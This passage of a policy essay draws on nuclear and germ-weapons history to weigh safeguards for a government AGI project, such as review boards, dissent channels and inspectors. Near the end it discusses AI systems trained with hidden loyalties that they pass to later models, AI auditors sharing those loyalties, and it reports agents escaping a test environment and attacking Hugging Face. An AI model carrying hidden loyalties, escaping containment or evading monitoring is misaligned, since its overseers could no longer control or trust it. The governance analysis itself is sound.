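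A new leader can drop a predecessor's commitment without admitting a mistake, which probably made it easier for Yeltsin to acknowledge what Gorbachev had denied. But new leaders also know the least. Truman had been president for under four months when the United States dropped the atomic bombs, and Gorbachev's government approved its two huge anti-SDI programmes four months after he took office.

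Shocks tended to help whoever had a proposal ready. Strauss asked for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb about a month after the Air Force detected the first Soviet atomic test, and the Soviet design bureaus responded to Reagan's 1983 missile-defence speech by proposing projects they already wanted to build. The Sverdlovsk deaths of 1979 should have helped opponents of the Soviet germ programme, but almost nobody who knew the cause was free to use that knowledge.

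Written reviews deserve less credit than they get. Soviet officials exchanged many documents about biological weapons in 1990, but the result was a false denial. Kissinger could question Admiral Vannoy face to face, and the reactor critics could question Shaw the same way, but nobody in the Soviet Foreign Ministry could do this with Yazov. Even good questioning had limits, since the United States kept its chemical weapons after Nixon's review.

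Dissenters were removed too late for their removal to explain most outcomes. Oppenheimer lost his clearance four years after Truman's order, and Weinberg lost his post in the same year that Shaw lost his. Such removals more likely affected the next dispute, because other people had seen what could happen to dissenters.

Expansionist groups usually won when work was already under way and the leader thought holding back was the greater risk. Cautious groups did best when someone with authority had his own reasons for wanting the limit. Laird, for example, hoped to save chemical weapons, and Gorbachev wanted missile cuts. Dissenting scientists gave both men useful arguments but probably did not motivate them.

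### Why one interested adviser tells a leader so little

Reagan and Brezhnev both depended on advisers who would have recommended more work in almost any circumstances. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much a decision-maker can learn from such an adviser.

Suppose the true need for a programme is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser knows the number. The leader wants the effort to match the need, while the adviser wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b, the adviser's bias. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual effort and the effort they wanted. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the leader cannot check it.

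Exact reports cannot last under these conditions. If the leader believed them, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 who knew that the need was 0.5 would report 0.6. The leader would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would add more, and the reports would soon become uninformative. Broad categories can last because the adviser can then mislead only by reporting the next category, which may produce more effort than even the adviser wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that communication always settles into ranges of this kind. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof but confirmed the theorem.

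At the boundary between two ranges, the adviser must be indifferent between reporting one and reporting the other. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, shows that each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest range has length x, the lengths of N ranges add up to

Nx + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since x must be positive, the adviser can send N distinguishable messages only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, gives the bias to the leader instead and gets an equivalent condition, because only the gap between adviser and leader matters.

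With b = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so only two messages are possible. The equation then gives x = 0.3. "Low" means a need between 0 and 0.3, and the leader responds with the midpoint, 0.15. "High" means a need between 0.3 and 1, and the leader responds with 0.65. An adviser who sees a need of exactly 0.3 would like an effort of 0.4, which is equally far from the leader's two responses. A bias of 0.05 allows three messages and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. At 0.25 or more there is only one range, so the adviser's message conveys no information.

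Two messages are much better than none. With no advice, the leader's average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) calculates that it falls to about 0.031 with two messages and a bias of 0.1. But the detail is missing where a government most needs it, because "high" covers everything from a modest need to an overwhelming one, while "low" is fairly precise. In these terms, Teller would have sounded much the same whether or not he had a real breakthrough.

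When an adviser wants less effort put into a programme than the leader does, the leader has trouble telling the adviser's serious warnings from mild ones, but learns more when the adviser admits that the weapon will probably work. The 1949 advisory committee opposed the Super, so its estimate of a better than even chance of success deserved more weight than the same estimate from Teller.

Wolitzky points out that the model does not apply where people can produce hard evidence, as they could in some of these disputes. The Idaho researchers, for example, could show where the emergency water had gone, so nobody had to rely on their opinions. The model also covers only one question at a time. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two goods wants only to make a sale. The seller can still say truthfully which good is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds.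 Similarly, a laboratory that always wants more money might give honest advice about which of its two designs to fund.

Some people also dislike lying, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Kartik, builds this possibility into the theory. Philip Rittenhouse's frankness at the reactor hearings looks like an example. Blume and colleagues found that a small chance of garbled messages can improve communication. A leader who allows for mistakes reacts less strongly to a low report, so the adviser risks less by sending one. The gain is tiny in their example with a bias of 0.1, where the error falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

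The model's most important assumption here is that the adviser knows the truth. In 1949 nobody knew whether a hydrogen bomb would work, and Teller was sincerely wrong about his own design. Even a perfectly honest adviser would not have solved that problem. The model also assumes that the leader knows how biased the adviser is, and Reagan may not have known this.

### What a second adviser adds

In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise*, a leader hears two fully informed advisers, one after the other. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if their biases are opposed. Even then, the leader does not learn the whole truth from one statement each, but can learn it from a debate that allows rebuttal.

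The four scientists on Stimson's panel had helped to lead the project, so their four signatures counted for little more than one. Acheson kept Johnson and Lilienthal mostly apart, so they had little chance to answer each other before Truman decided. Nixon, by contrast, heard General Wheeler and DuBridge disagree about the biological stockpile in the same meeting.

Opposed advisers are only useful if both know the facts. The Soviet Foreign Ministry could not serve as a useful opposing adviser on biological weapons because it depended on the Defence Ministry for its facts. The economist Shih En Lu (2017) found that when advisers' observations may contain errors, a leader can no longer get the full truth by comparing their accounts. Lu's results favour advisers with small and opposite biases. Johnson and Lilienthal were a poor pair by that standard, because they disagreed about almost everything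 to do with the bomb.

### Access in open and closed states

In *The paradox of state strength*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista (1995) found that an international network of disarmament advocates had considerable success in changing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and strategic defences in the 1980s. As the Soviet system opened up after 1989, the network's members could promote their ideas more freely but were less effective at getting them carried out. Outsiders have few ways to influence policy in a closed, centralised state, but if they persuade the leader, they may not need to persuade many others. An open state gives them more ways to influence policy, but their opponents can use these too.

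Velikhov fits this pattern, as he brought in American seismologists despite opposition in the Politburo. The Foreign Ministry officials of 1992 do too. They could complain openly about the biological weapons managers but obtained nothing from them.

The Soviet biological weapons programme does not fit this pattern well. Contact with American scientists achieved nothing there, because the Soviet scientists who knew about the programme could not talk about it. Centralisation also did not make the programme's managers obey the Politburo.

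The American cases also look less open than the contrast suggests. McMahon used Congress to push for the hydrogen bomb, and citizens' groups used public hearings against the Atomic Energy Commission. But Meselson reached Kissinger because they were friends, Teller had direct access to Reagan, and Sacks stopped an executive order with a telephone call. For decisions a president makes alone, knowing someone close to him seems to have mattered about as much in Washington as in Moscow.

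### How leaders manage scientists

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans asks why so many attempts to build nuclear weapons go badly. He reports that at least half of the projects launched since 1970 have definitively failed, and that even the successful ones have generally taken far longer than expected. He blames rulers in developing countries who undermine their scientists' professionalism. States that run on personal loyalty, he argues, lack the settled rules and procedures that can contain a meddling leader. Hymans was arguing against "proliferation determinism", the belief that getting the bomb is now so easy that its spread is inevitable. All the reviewers in an International Security Studies Forum (ISSF) roundtable praised the book.

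Some of the evidence here supports Hymans. Shaw's strict demands helped delay the most important reactor safety test, and the Soviet biological programme, under close KGB control, still stockpiled only older strains after nearly twenty years. The Manhattan Project fits less well, because Groves imposed tight security and still had a bomb in three years, though Los Alamos itself was fairly open.

Hymans measures success by whether the weapon gets built, so his advice does not cover whether a leader should build it. In a talk covered in the University of Louisville's *Grawemeyer winner says scientists hold key to nuclear weapons success*, he advised leaders to give scientists autonomy and "not to continually push them into politics". This is good advice for keeping up morale, but a rule that protects scientists from political pressure can easily silence them too. Roosevelt's decision to keep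 atomic scientists out of policy left the Chicago objectors without a proper channel in 1945.

### India, 1966–74

India's first nuclear explosion is a hard test for the idea that a cautious group needs a sponsor in charge of the programme. In October 1964, the month China tested its first nuclear weapon, the Indian programme's founder, Homi Bhabha, declared that India could make a bomb within 18 months of deciding to. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, his advocacy was among the pressures that led Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri to allow work on a "peaceful nuclear explosion", supposedly for digging tunnels and levelling mountains.

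Bhabha died suddenly in 1966, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi replaced him with Vikram Sarabhai, who doubted that a bomb made sense. *Unfriendly guardians* (Ji, 2021) shows from papers of the prime minister's secretariat that Sarabhai was the favoured candidate from the start. M. R. Srinivasan, an engineer in the programme, recalled that Bhabha had authorised a small group to study the explosion but that Sarabhai said it was not a priority, according to the Indian website DailyO. Frontline's *1974* recounts that Sarabhai also asked what the point was if India had no means of delivering a weapon, and cites scholars who think he was mainly worried about the reaction abroad.

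The cautious side lost, even though it had a new leader at the head of the agency and a serious argument about usefulness. Late in 1967 Homi Sethna and Raja Ramanna, who led the main nuclear laboratory at Trombay, began a larger effort on explosives than any before it. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's First Bomb* says their reasons for the timing are not completely clear, but notes that China had just tested a thermonuclear weapon. Work on the implosion system started in 1969. Sarabhai died at the end of 1971, Sethna succeeded him, and India exploded its device on 18 May 1974.

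Sarabhai held a title much like Ray's, but Ray took research away from Shaw and then forced him out, while Sethna and Ramanna kept their laboratory. Ji finds that the change of leadership in 1966 decentralised scientific authority, which may have made it harder for Sarabhai to stop Sethna and Ramanna. The Indian case therefore narrows the finding about sponsors, who need control of the people doing the work as well as the senior post.

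Sarabhai's objection about delivery has never quite been settled. Frontline says the 1974 device was not a deliverable weapon, but DailyO says it was. He was right to worry about the reaction abroad, since Pakistan sped up its programme soon afterwards.

### China's dispute of 1961

China's leaders argued in 1961 about whether to continue their bomb project. The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise rapidly, had failed disastrously, and the Soviet Union had withdrawn its technicians. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, some officials doubted that continuing was prudent, but Mao decided that the project must go on.

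The shocks of those years made the bomb harder to build and afford, and they reduced the project's scope but did not stop it. Chinese officials shut an unfinished plutonium plant after the Soviet experts left, and the first bombs used enriched uranium instead. The shocks should have helped the cautious side, but the project continued because the one sponsor whose support was indispensable wanted the bomb. In this respect China resembles the Manhattan Project more than the Soviet reply to SDI, where Gorbachev had his own reasons to spend less.

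In 1963 China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, admitted to Japanese correspondents that economic trouble and the quarrel with Moscow had seriously delayed the bomb programme. Time's *Red China* reported his estimate that a first test was still "several years" away. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, so Chen may have been hiding how close it was or may not have known.

The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* credits the programme's success to steady party support, good organisation, and the Central Committee and the army, which protected the project from Mao's interference. This fits Hymans's argument about meddling rulers, although he might have expected China to fail. It is also compatible with Mao's role in 1961, since he could decide that the work would continue while others kept him from telling the scientists how to do it.

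## What the cases imply for a state-led AI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI) (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Two years later no such programme exists. Private companies still own the leading models, and the Energy Department's Genesis Mission is far smaller. If a president decided to build one, somebody would have to decide who inside it could raise objections and who would have to listen to them.

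### What people have proposed

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government AI project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that one would exist in some form by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture under defence contracts, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He says his main claim is only a prediction, but he spends most of the chapter arguing that the alternatives are worse.

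Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts to propose seven "safety features" for a project that the government has already decided to build. She takes no position on whether centralising would be wise.

| Feature | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical staff report regularly, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability; there are channels for emergencies and for dissent |
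| Pause protocols | Work stops at set danger thresholds; junior staff and the president can both halt a training run |
| Board oversight | Technical experts have legal power to refuse large training runs and risky uses |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks that people follow the safety rules; another estimates the risk |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts separate from the builders track rivals and plan for crises |
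| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how much authority AI researchers get and how far they may speed up the work |

Chessen and Martell (2025) object to the Manhattan model itself. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, they argue that a secret military project would feed public suspicion and draw the United States into a contest to build power stations and data centres, which China does very well. They would prefer an open, civilian programme like Apollo. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 per cent of national output a year, so Chessen and Martell are not asking for a cheaper effort.

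Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want countries to build the means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. They rate a US national project as a high risk for loss of control over AI, war and lasting authoritarian rule, and as a low risk only for misuse. They rate the present light-touch approach as equally bad on loss of control and worse on misuse, but somewhat better on war and authoritarian rule. These are the judgements of two people who consider extinction the default outcome of building superhuman AI soon. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers an international project as another alternative.

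### One project or several

Aschenbrenner's best argument for a state-led project is that no private company can keep its models from a determined Chinese intelligence service, and a lead is worthless once a rival has stolen the models. He also argues that a chief executive should not command what will amount to a weapon, and that competing companies cannot easily slow down when the evidence points to danger. A single project with a clear lead could use some of that time for safety work.

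Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could set one list of dangerous abilities that would require work to stop. If a company stops alone, a competitor may overtake it. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed for this by letting the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer pulled ahead.

The historical cases offer some support for centralising. The only clear victory for a cautious group came in a programme the government owned outright, where Nixon could end production with a memorandum. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models from the market in June 2026, but this did not stop the company from developing others.

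The research group Forethought doubts that centralising would bring large gains. In a rough note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), it argues that regulation could also restrain racing between American companies, and that companies sometimes compete to look safer. Pooling all computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause later. But China might centralise too, and a government that had justified its project as a race would find it politically hard to slow down. A single project would probably be easier to guard, but spies would also try harder to get in.

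Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. It argues that if AI development were centralised, fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose wrongdoing, and officials could remove checks and balances more easily than companies can opt out of competition. Its best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", but it stresses how uncertain this is.

The cases support Forethought's concern about losing outside experts. The reactor critics of 1972 could consult physicists at MIT and engineers at Oak Ridge, but still needed leaked memoranda. The Soviet germ programme had almost no informed outside critics. A single AI project would probably employ most of the people able to judge its work. Hastings-Woodhouse anticipates this problem and suggests recruiting the board from independent research organisations.

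### Where the historical comparison is weak

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works acknowledge several large differences. Private companies lead AI development, the technology moves faster, it has uses throughout the economy, and software is much harder for inspectors to monitor than uranium. AI also lacks the kind of agreement about its danger that followed Hiroshima.

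Private ownership changes who can stop the work. Congress could have closed Fort Detrick by refusing to fund it, but AI companies can raise money from investors. A merged national project would depend more on public funds, but it would also bring in both executives with their own access to the president and shareholders who expected products to sell.

Nixon's staff could argue that germ weapons had no clear military purpose, which helped their case. Nobody can say this about AI, and because it also has commercial uses, a leader who halted it would have to explain the loss to businesses as well as generals. Commercial reactors are the closer precedent. The Atomic Energy Commission kept licensing plants while experts were still arguing about cooling.

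Speed may matter even more. Truman's advisers argued for about three months, and the reactor hearings lasted a year and a half. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run for three months while new intelligence suggests that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. A procedure that takes a year would be too slow to help them.

Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison. People can use nuclear history to find concepts, learn what fails and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if the two technologies are not much alike. This argument supports using history for warnings more than using it to predict success. A manager can underfund an inconvenient safety team in any technology programme, but Nixon's decision is harder to copy because it depended on the weapon being nearly useless to its owner.

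### When AI replaces the staff

Unlike the technologies in these cases, AI could replace the people inside the project, which would weaken every safeguard that relies on them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or tell someone about it. If AI outperformed the best human experts, a very small group might be able to seize power without these people's help.

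Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves, but it could also end up that way without a plot. For example, developers might train a military system to obey both the law and the head of state without telling it which comes first, and it might then carry out an illegal order. An executive with exclusive use of advanced AI could also have it build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to the systems they designed. A few people could also keep the best tools for strategy, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

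These scenarios involve AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. A milder problem would arrive much sooner, because as AI took over more of the work, fewer people would know enough to tell outsiders what the project was doing. Much of what outsiders learned about past programmes came from employees, such as the Atomic Energy Commission's leakers or Vladimir Pasechnik. A project with fifty employees and a million AI agents would also have few people who could form a cautious group.

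Obedient AI might carry out an order to stop more faithfully than the Soviet managers did. Developers could also train it to report abuses, and Forethought suggests that AI systems should alert independent parties when anyone asks for help with a coup. But whoever controls the training also controls whether the system reports anything. AI agents also do not always do what their developers intend. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment.

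A state-led AI project should probably keep more people in sensitive work than efficiency alone would justify. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a hard limit on how much AI may speed up research, because research that went thirty times faster could need thirty times as many hours of human review.

### Safety review outside the building agency

The Atomic Energy Commission licensed the reactors it promoted, and its record is the main argument for giving a separate body the power to refuse a dangerous step. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each new stage: starting to train a model, moving to the later phase of training, using the model inside the project, and giving it access to more systems or data. Before each vote, the builders would have to present a safety case, an evidence-based argument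 that the next step is safe.

She points to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, as a model for choosing the members. It has up to five members, no more than three from one party, and the Senate must confirm them. But the department can reject this board's recommendations, and she wants the AI board's decisions to be binding. The closest precedent she finds for that power is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five commissioners set binding rules on reactor safety.

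The drawback would be delay. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

A board would also probably lack either expertise or independence. The Ergen task force on reactor meltdowns had expertise but little independence. In AI, people even disagree about who counts as an expert on catastrophic risk. Legal separation offers limited protection, as Trump showed in 2025 by dismissing a sitting nuclear commissioner. A separate board would make it harder for the builders to ignore a safety problem, but it could not settle questions that nobody knows how to answer.

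### A safety office with its own budget and access to the leader

Milton Shaw cut research on reactor safety to protect the breeder reactor, and Roy Woodruff's director preferred that Woodruff not send his corrections to Washington. An office inside the project could avoid both problems if Congress funded it separately and its head could brief the president without the builders' permission.

Urgent warnings would also need a fast route. Since 1959, American agencies have used a system called CRITIC to send the president and other senior officials intelligence about imminent threats. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adapting it for reports that a model has shown a dangerous ability.

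Safety staff who work apart from the builders may not hear what is going on. A 1983 National Research Council report on federal risk assessment recommended that officials distinguish clearly between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it, but it did not recommend separate staffs because they might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse would still separate safety staff from builders, but would have the two groups meet often, perhaps weekly.

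Access may also achieve little by itself. Ralph Bard sat on the Interim Committee in 1945 and changed nothing. A leader who knows that an office exists to give warnings will discount them, just as he should discount a laboratory's constant requests for money. Making the warnings testable would help somewhat. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the risk team to estimate the probability of each bad outcome before every new stage, and a leader could later compare these estimates with events. However, the team can only build a track record this way on small failures, not on catastrophes.

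### Written options

Truman was never presented with Fermi and Rabi's idea of a test ban as an option, whereas Memorandum 59 required every agency to take a position on the same written list of options. A rule that the president must receive written options before any major step in an AI project would make omissions like the one in Truman's case less likely.

Preparing the list takes time. Nixon's main review took six months, and a later one, on toxins, took just under two months. Even two months would be too slow in the kind of crisis Aschenbrenner describes, so officials would have to write some options in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests detailed plans for an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese breakthrough, the theft of a model, and an attempt by people inside the project to seize power.

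Whoever drafts the list of options can still leave out an inconvenient one. Officials could limit this power by letting any agency, or any group of dissenting scientists, add an option in its own words. No rule can stop a president from deciding over the phone, as Trump did in May 2026.

### Assigned opposing advocates

The political scientist Alexander George wanted opponents to argue in front of the president, under rules that gave each side a fair chance. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972) describes a "mixed system", in which a manager organises a balanced debate between advocates from different parts of the government, or from outside it if necessary. George wanted the president's national security adviser to do this job without also acting as a policy adviser or public spokesman. His *Rejoinder to "Comment" by I. M. Destler* (1972) names the Indochina crisis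 of 1954 and the Cuban missile crisis among the cases where such debate had been useful.

The best example of sincere disagreement in these cases is the exchange between General Wheeler and DuBridge in November 1969. A devil's advocate argues for a position on instruction. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, which reassesses both methods after three decades of research, finds that devil's advocates help somewhat against conformity but are hard to use well. An AI project is likely to have plenty of real disagreement, so its manager could give the genuine opponents staff and time instead of appointing someone to play the part.

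Open debate can make enemies, as Acheson found with Johnson and Lilienthal. The same article warns presidents against both destructive conflict and excessive agreement.

Keeping the manager neutral is harder. In *Foreign Policy Under Carter*, Moens (1990) tested George's model on four decisions and argued that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, turned from a broker into an advocate. Kissinger also attached his own recommendation to the options he sent Nixon, so even the 1969 review lacked the neutral manager George wanted. An ambitious official who sees the president every day has little reason to stay neutral, but a less ambitious one may lack the standing to make a cabinet secretary answer questions.

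### A second technical team

In the autumn of 1949, nobody outside the programme checked whether the only available design for the Super would work. A single AI project would be even harder to check, because no other American laboratory would have comparable models. Forethought warns that the project's own audits would be unreliable, because the AI systems doing the audits might have the same secret loyalties they were meant to detect. A second team with its own models and computers could run an independent test.

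A second AI team would take researchers and computing power from the first and give spies another target. Livermore's history suggests that a second laboratory could also become a permanent source of proposals for new weapons. The second AI team should therefore be allowed to test systems but not to build the project's next one. This restriction might make it hard to keep the best researchers, who may prefer building to testing.

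The project would also need independent assessments of its rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the analysts who follow Chinese progress to work apart from the builders, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. In 1949, some of the warnings of a Soviet lead came from physicists who wanted to build the hydrogen bomb. Separation would remove this motive, but analysts could still honestly overestimate or underestimate a rival. The Allies feared a German bomb for too long, and Los Alamos expected the first Soviet test three years later than it happened.

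### Legislators with clearance

Forethought wants several members of the legislature, from every major party, to know what the project's AI can do and how people are using it. Legislators can refuse funding, and the president cannot dismiss them. No Soviet legislator had the knowledge or the power to question the biological weapons programme.

More people with access means more possible leaks, and members of Congress who learned something alarming could not tell voters. Existing law partly addresses this by requiring the Defense Department's inspector general to report to Congress twice a year. The public receives the reports within 60 days, without any material whose release would threaten national security. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this could apply to an AI project run under a defence contract.

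The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the strongest evidence against relying on legislators to oversee such a project. Its members had clearances and took a close interest, but they used their position to press for the hydrogen bomb and later to protect Shaw. A committee that oversees a single programme can easily come to champion it. Replacing some members regularly might help, as new members helped Dixy Lee Ray against Shaw in 1973.

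### Protection for people who object

Oppenheimer lost his clearance, and Morris Rosen lost his post after his warning about emergency cooling. A researcher in a state AI project would have reason to fear either outcome. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that federal law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. But someone who fears an unprecedented kind of accident may be unable to show that the danger is specific. It is also unclear whether the law protects people who use an agency's internal dissent channel.

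She would copy a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, review a technical disagreement. The objector can appeal, and can stay anonymous by having someone else present the case. She also wants any member of the technical staff to be able to halt a training run, as Toyota workers can stop a production line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

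A saboteur could also use the right to call a pause, and a spy could pass off a leak as a safety warning. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was a trusted colleague at Los Alamos. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour. A stricter rule would let staff only request a pause, but she doubts this would be fast enough in an emergency.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell dissent from misconduct. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was its main technical contact with METR, an independent non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had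 communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

Balesni thought OpenAI was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, and he denied doing so. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that how OpenAI handled their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

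OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. In its full statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not say what the further breach was. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it was about to finalise contracts with outside safety assessors.

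Some evidence supports each side. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an earlier post in which Korbak was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad he was allowed to say so, which suggests that the company tolerated a good deal of criticism. But it dismissed three prominent safety researchers at once and gave the public no details. Mowshowitz, who is critical of OpenAI, reports that most outsiders who discussed the matter believed the researchers. Both accounts could be partly true, because the researchers may have broken a rule that the company would have overlooked in less troublesome employees.

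OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He claims it was for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. OpenAI saw this as leaking sensitive information. Yet his own plan for a government project includes constant monitoring of researchers and would give them less freedom to leave, whereas Joseph Rotblat was able to resign from the Manhattan Project.

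In both disputes the employer decided what was secret and also whether someone had broken the rules. A state project could instead let an outside panel, cleared to see the evidence, decide whether someone had broken the rules. One objection is that a secret project cannot work if it has to keep people its managers do not trust, so the panel might have to let managers suspend someone's access immediately and then review the suspension quickly.

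### Checks that people obey orders

The CIA kept shellfish toxin after Nixon renounced toxin weapons, and the people who had run the Soviet germ programme were in charge of closing it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with the Biological Weapons Convention, which relied on countries to report on themselves.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the AI project, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, but with much more technical expertise. Forethought also proposes recording a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that anyone could check later whether somebody had altered it.

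These checks are weaker for software than for weapons. An inspector can weigh anthrax, but computers look the same whatever they are calculating. A model's fingerprint can reveal that someone has changed it, but not that someone has hidden a copy or trained another model. Inspectors would therefore need records of how the project used its computers, and spies would want those records. The United States once rejected a proposed way of verifying the germ weapons treaty because it feared that proprietary information would be exposed.

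An inspector who reports only to the leader is also of little use if the leader prefers not to act, as Gorbachev did over the Soviet biological weapons programme. The inspector should therefore report to Congress as well, even though more people would then know the project's secrets.

### The expansionist's case

An expansionist could accept each of these safeguards separately and still object to the whole set. Suppose a safe step needs approval from five bodies, each of which independently approves such steps nine times out of ten. All five will approve it only 59 per cent of the time. Meanwhile, a rival with fewer rules keeps working. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months could be decisive in war, a review as long as Nixon's could use up that lead.

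Delay could even make the technology less safe. A country well ahead of its rivals has time to stop and test, but if delay leaves it only just ahead, it will be tempted to take chances. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In the same model, spending on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages people to deploy immature systems sooner.

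This is a serious argument, but it assumes a project can build and keep a lead. Hatz reports Ord's view that ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research at the end. If so, it would be better to do much of that research early, while the project was still growing. The hydrogen bomb case also suggests that waiting can do less harm than people fear at the time, although York could show this only by using Soviet test dates that Truman did not have.

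The expansionist's other objection is that someone could capture a veto. On a five-member board that needed four votes, two members could block every step. They might sincerely oppose the whole project, or be allies of a company that wanted to hold back a competitor's design. A president could also capture the board by appointing people who approved everything, and the public would then trust a review that had become a formality.

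One answer is to give the board a deadline and let the president overrule it, but only in a signed document that explains why and goes to the cleared legislators. This would keep a few appointees from stopping the project indefinitely and make clear who had taken the risk. It would not restrain a president determined to go ahead, and Truman, for example, would probably have signed such a document in January 1950.
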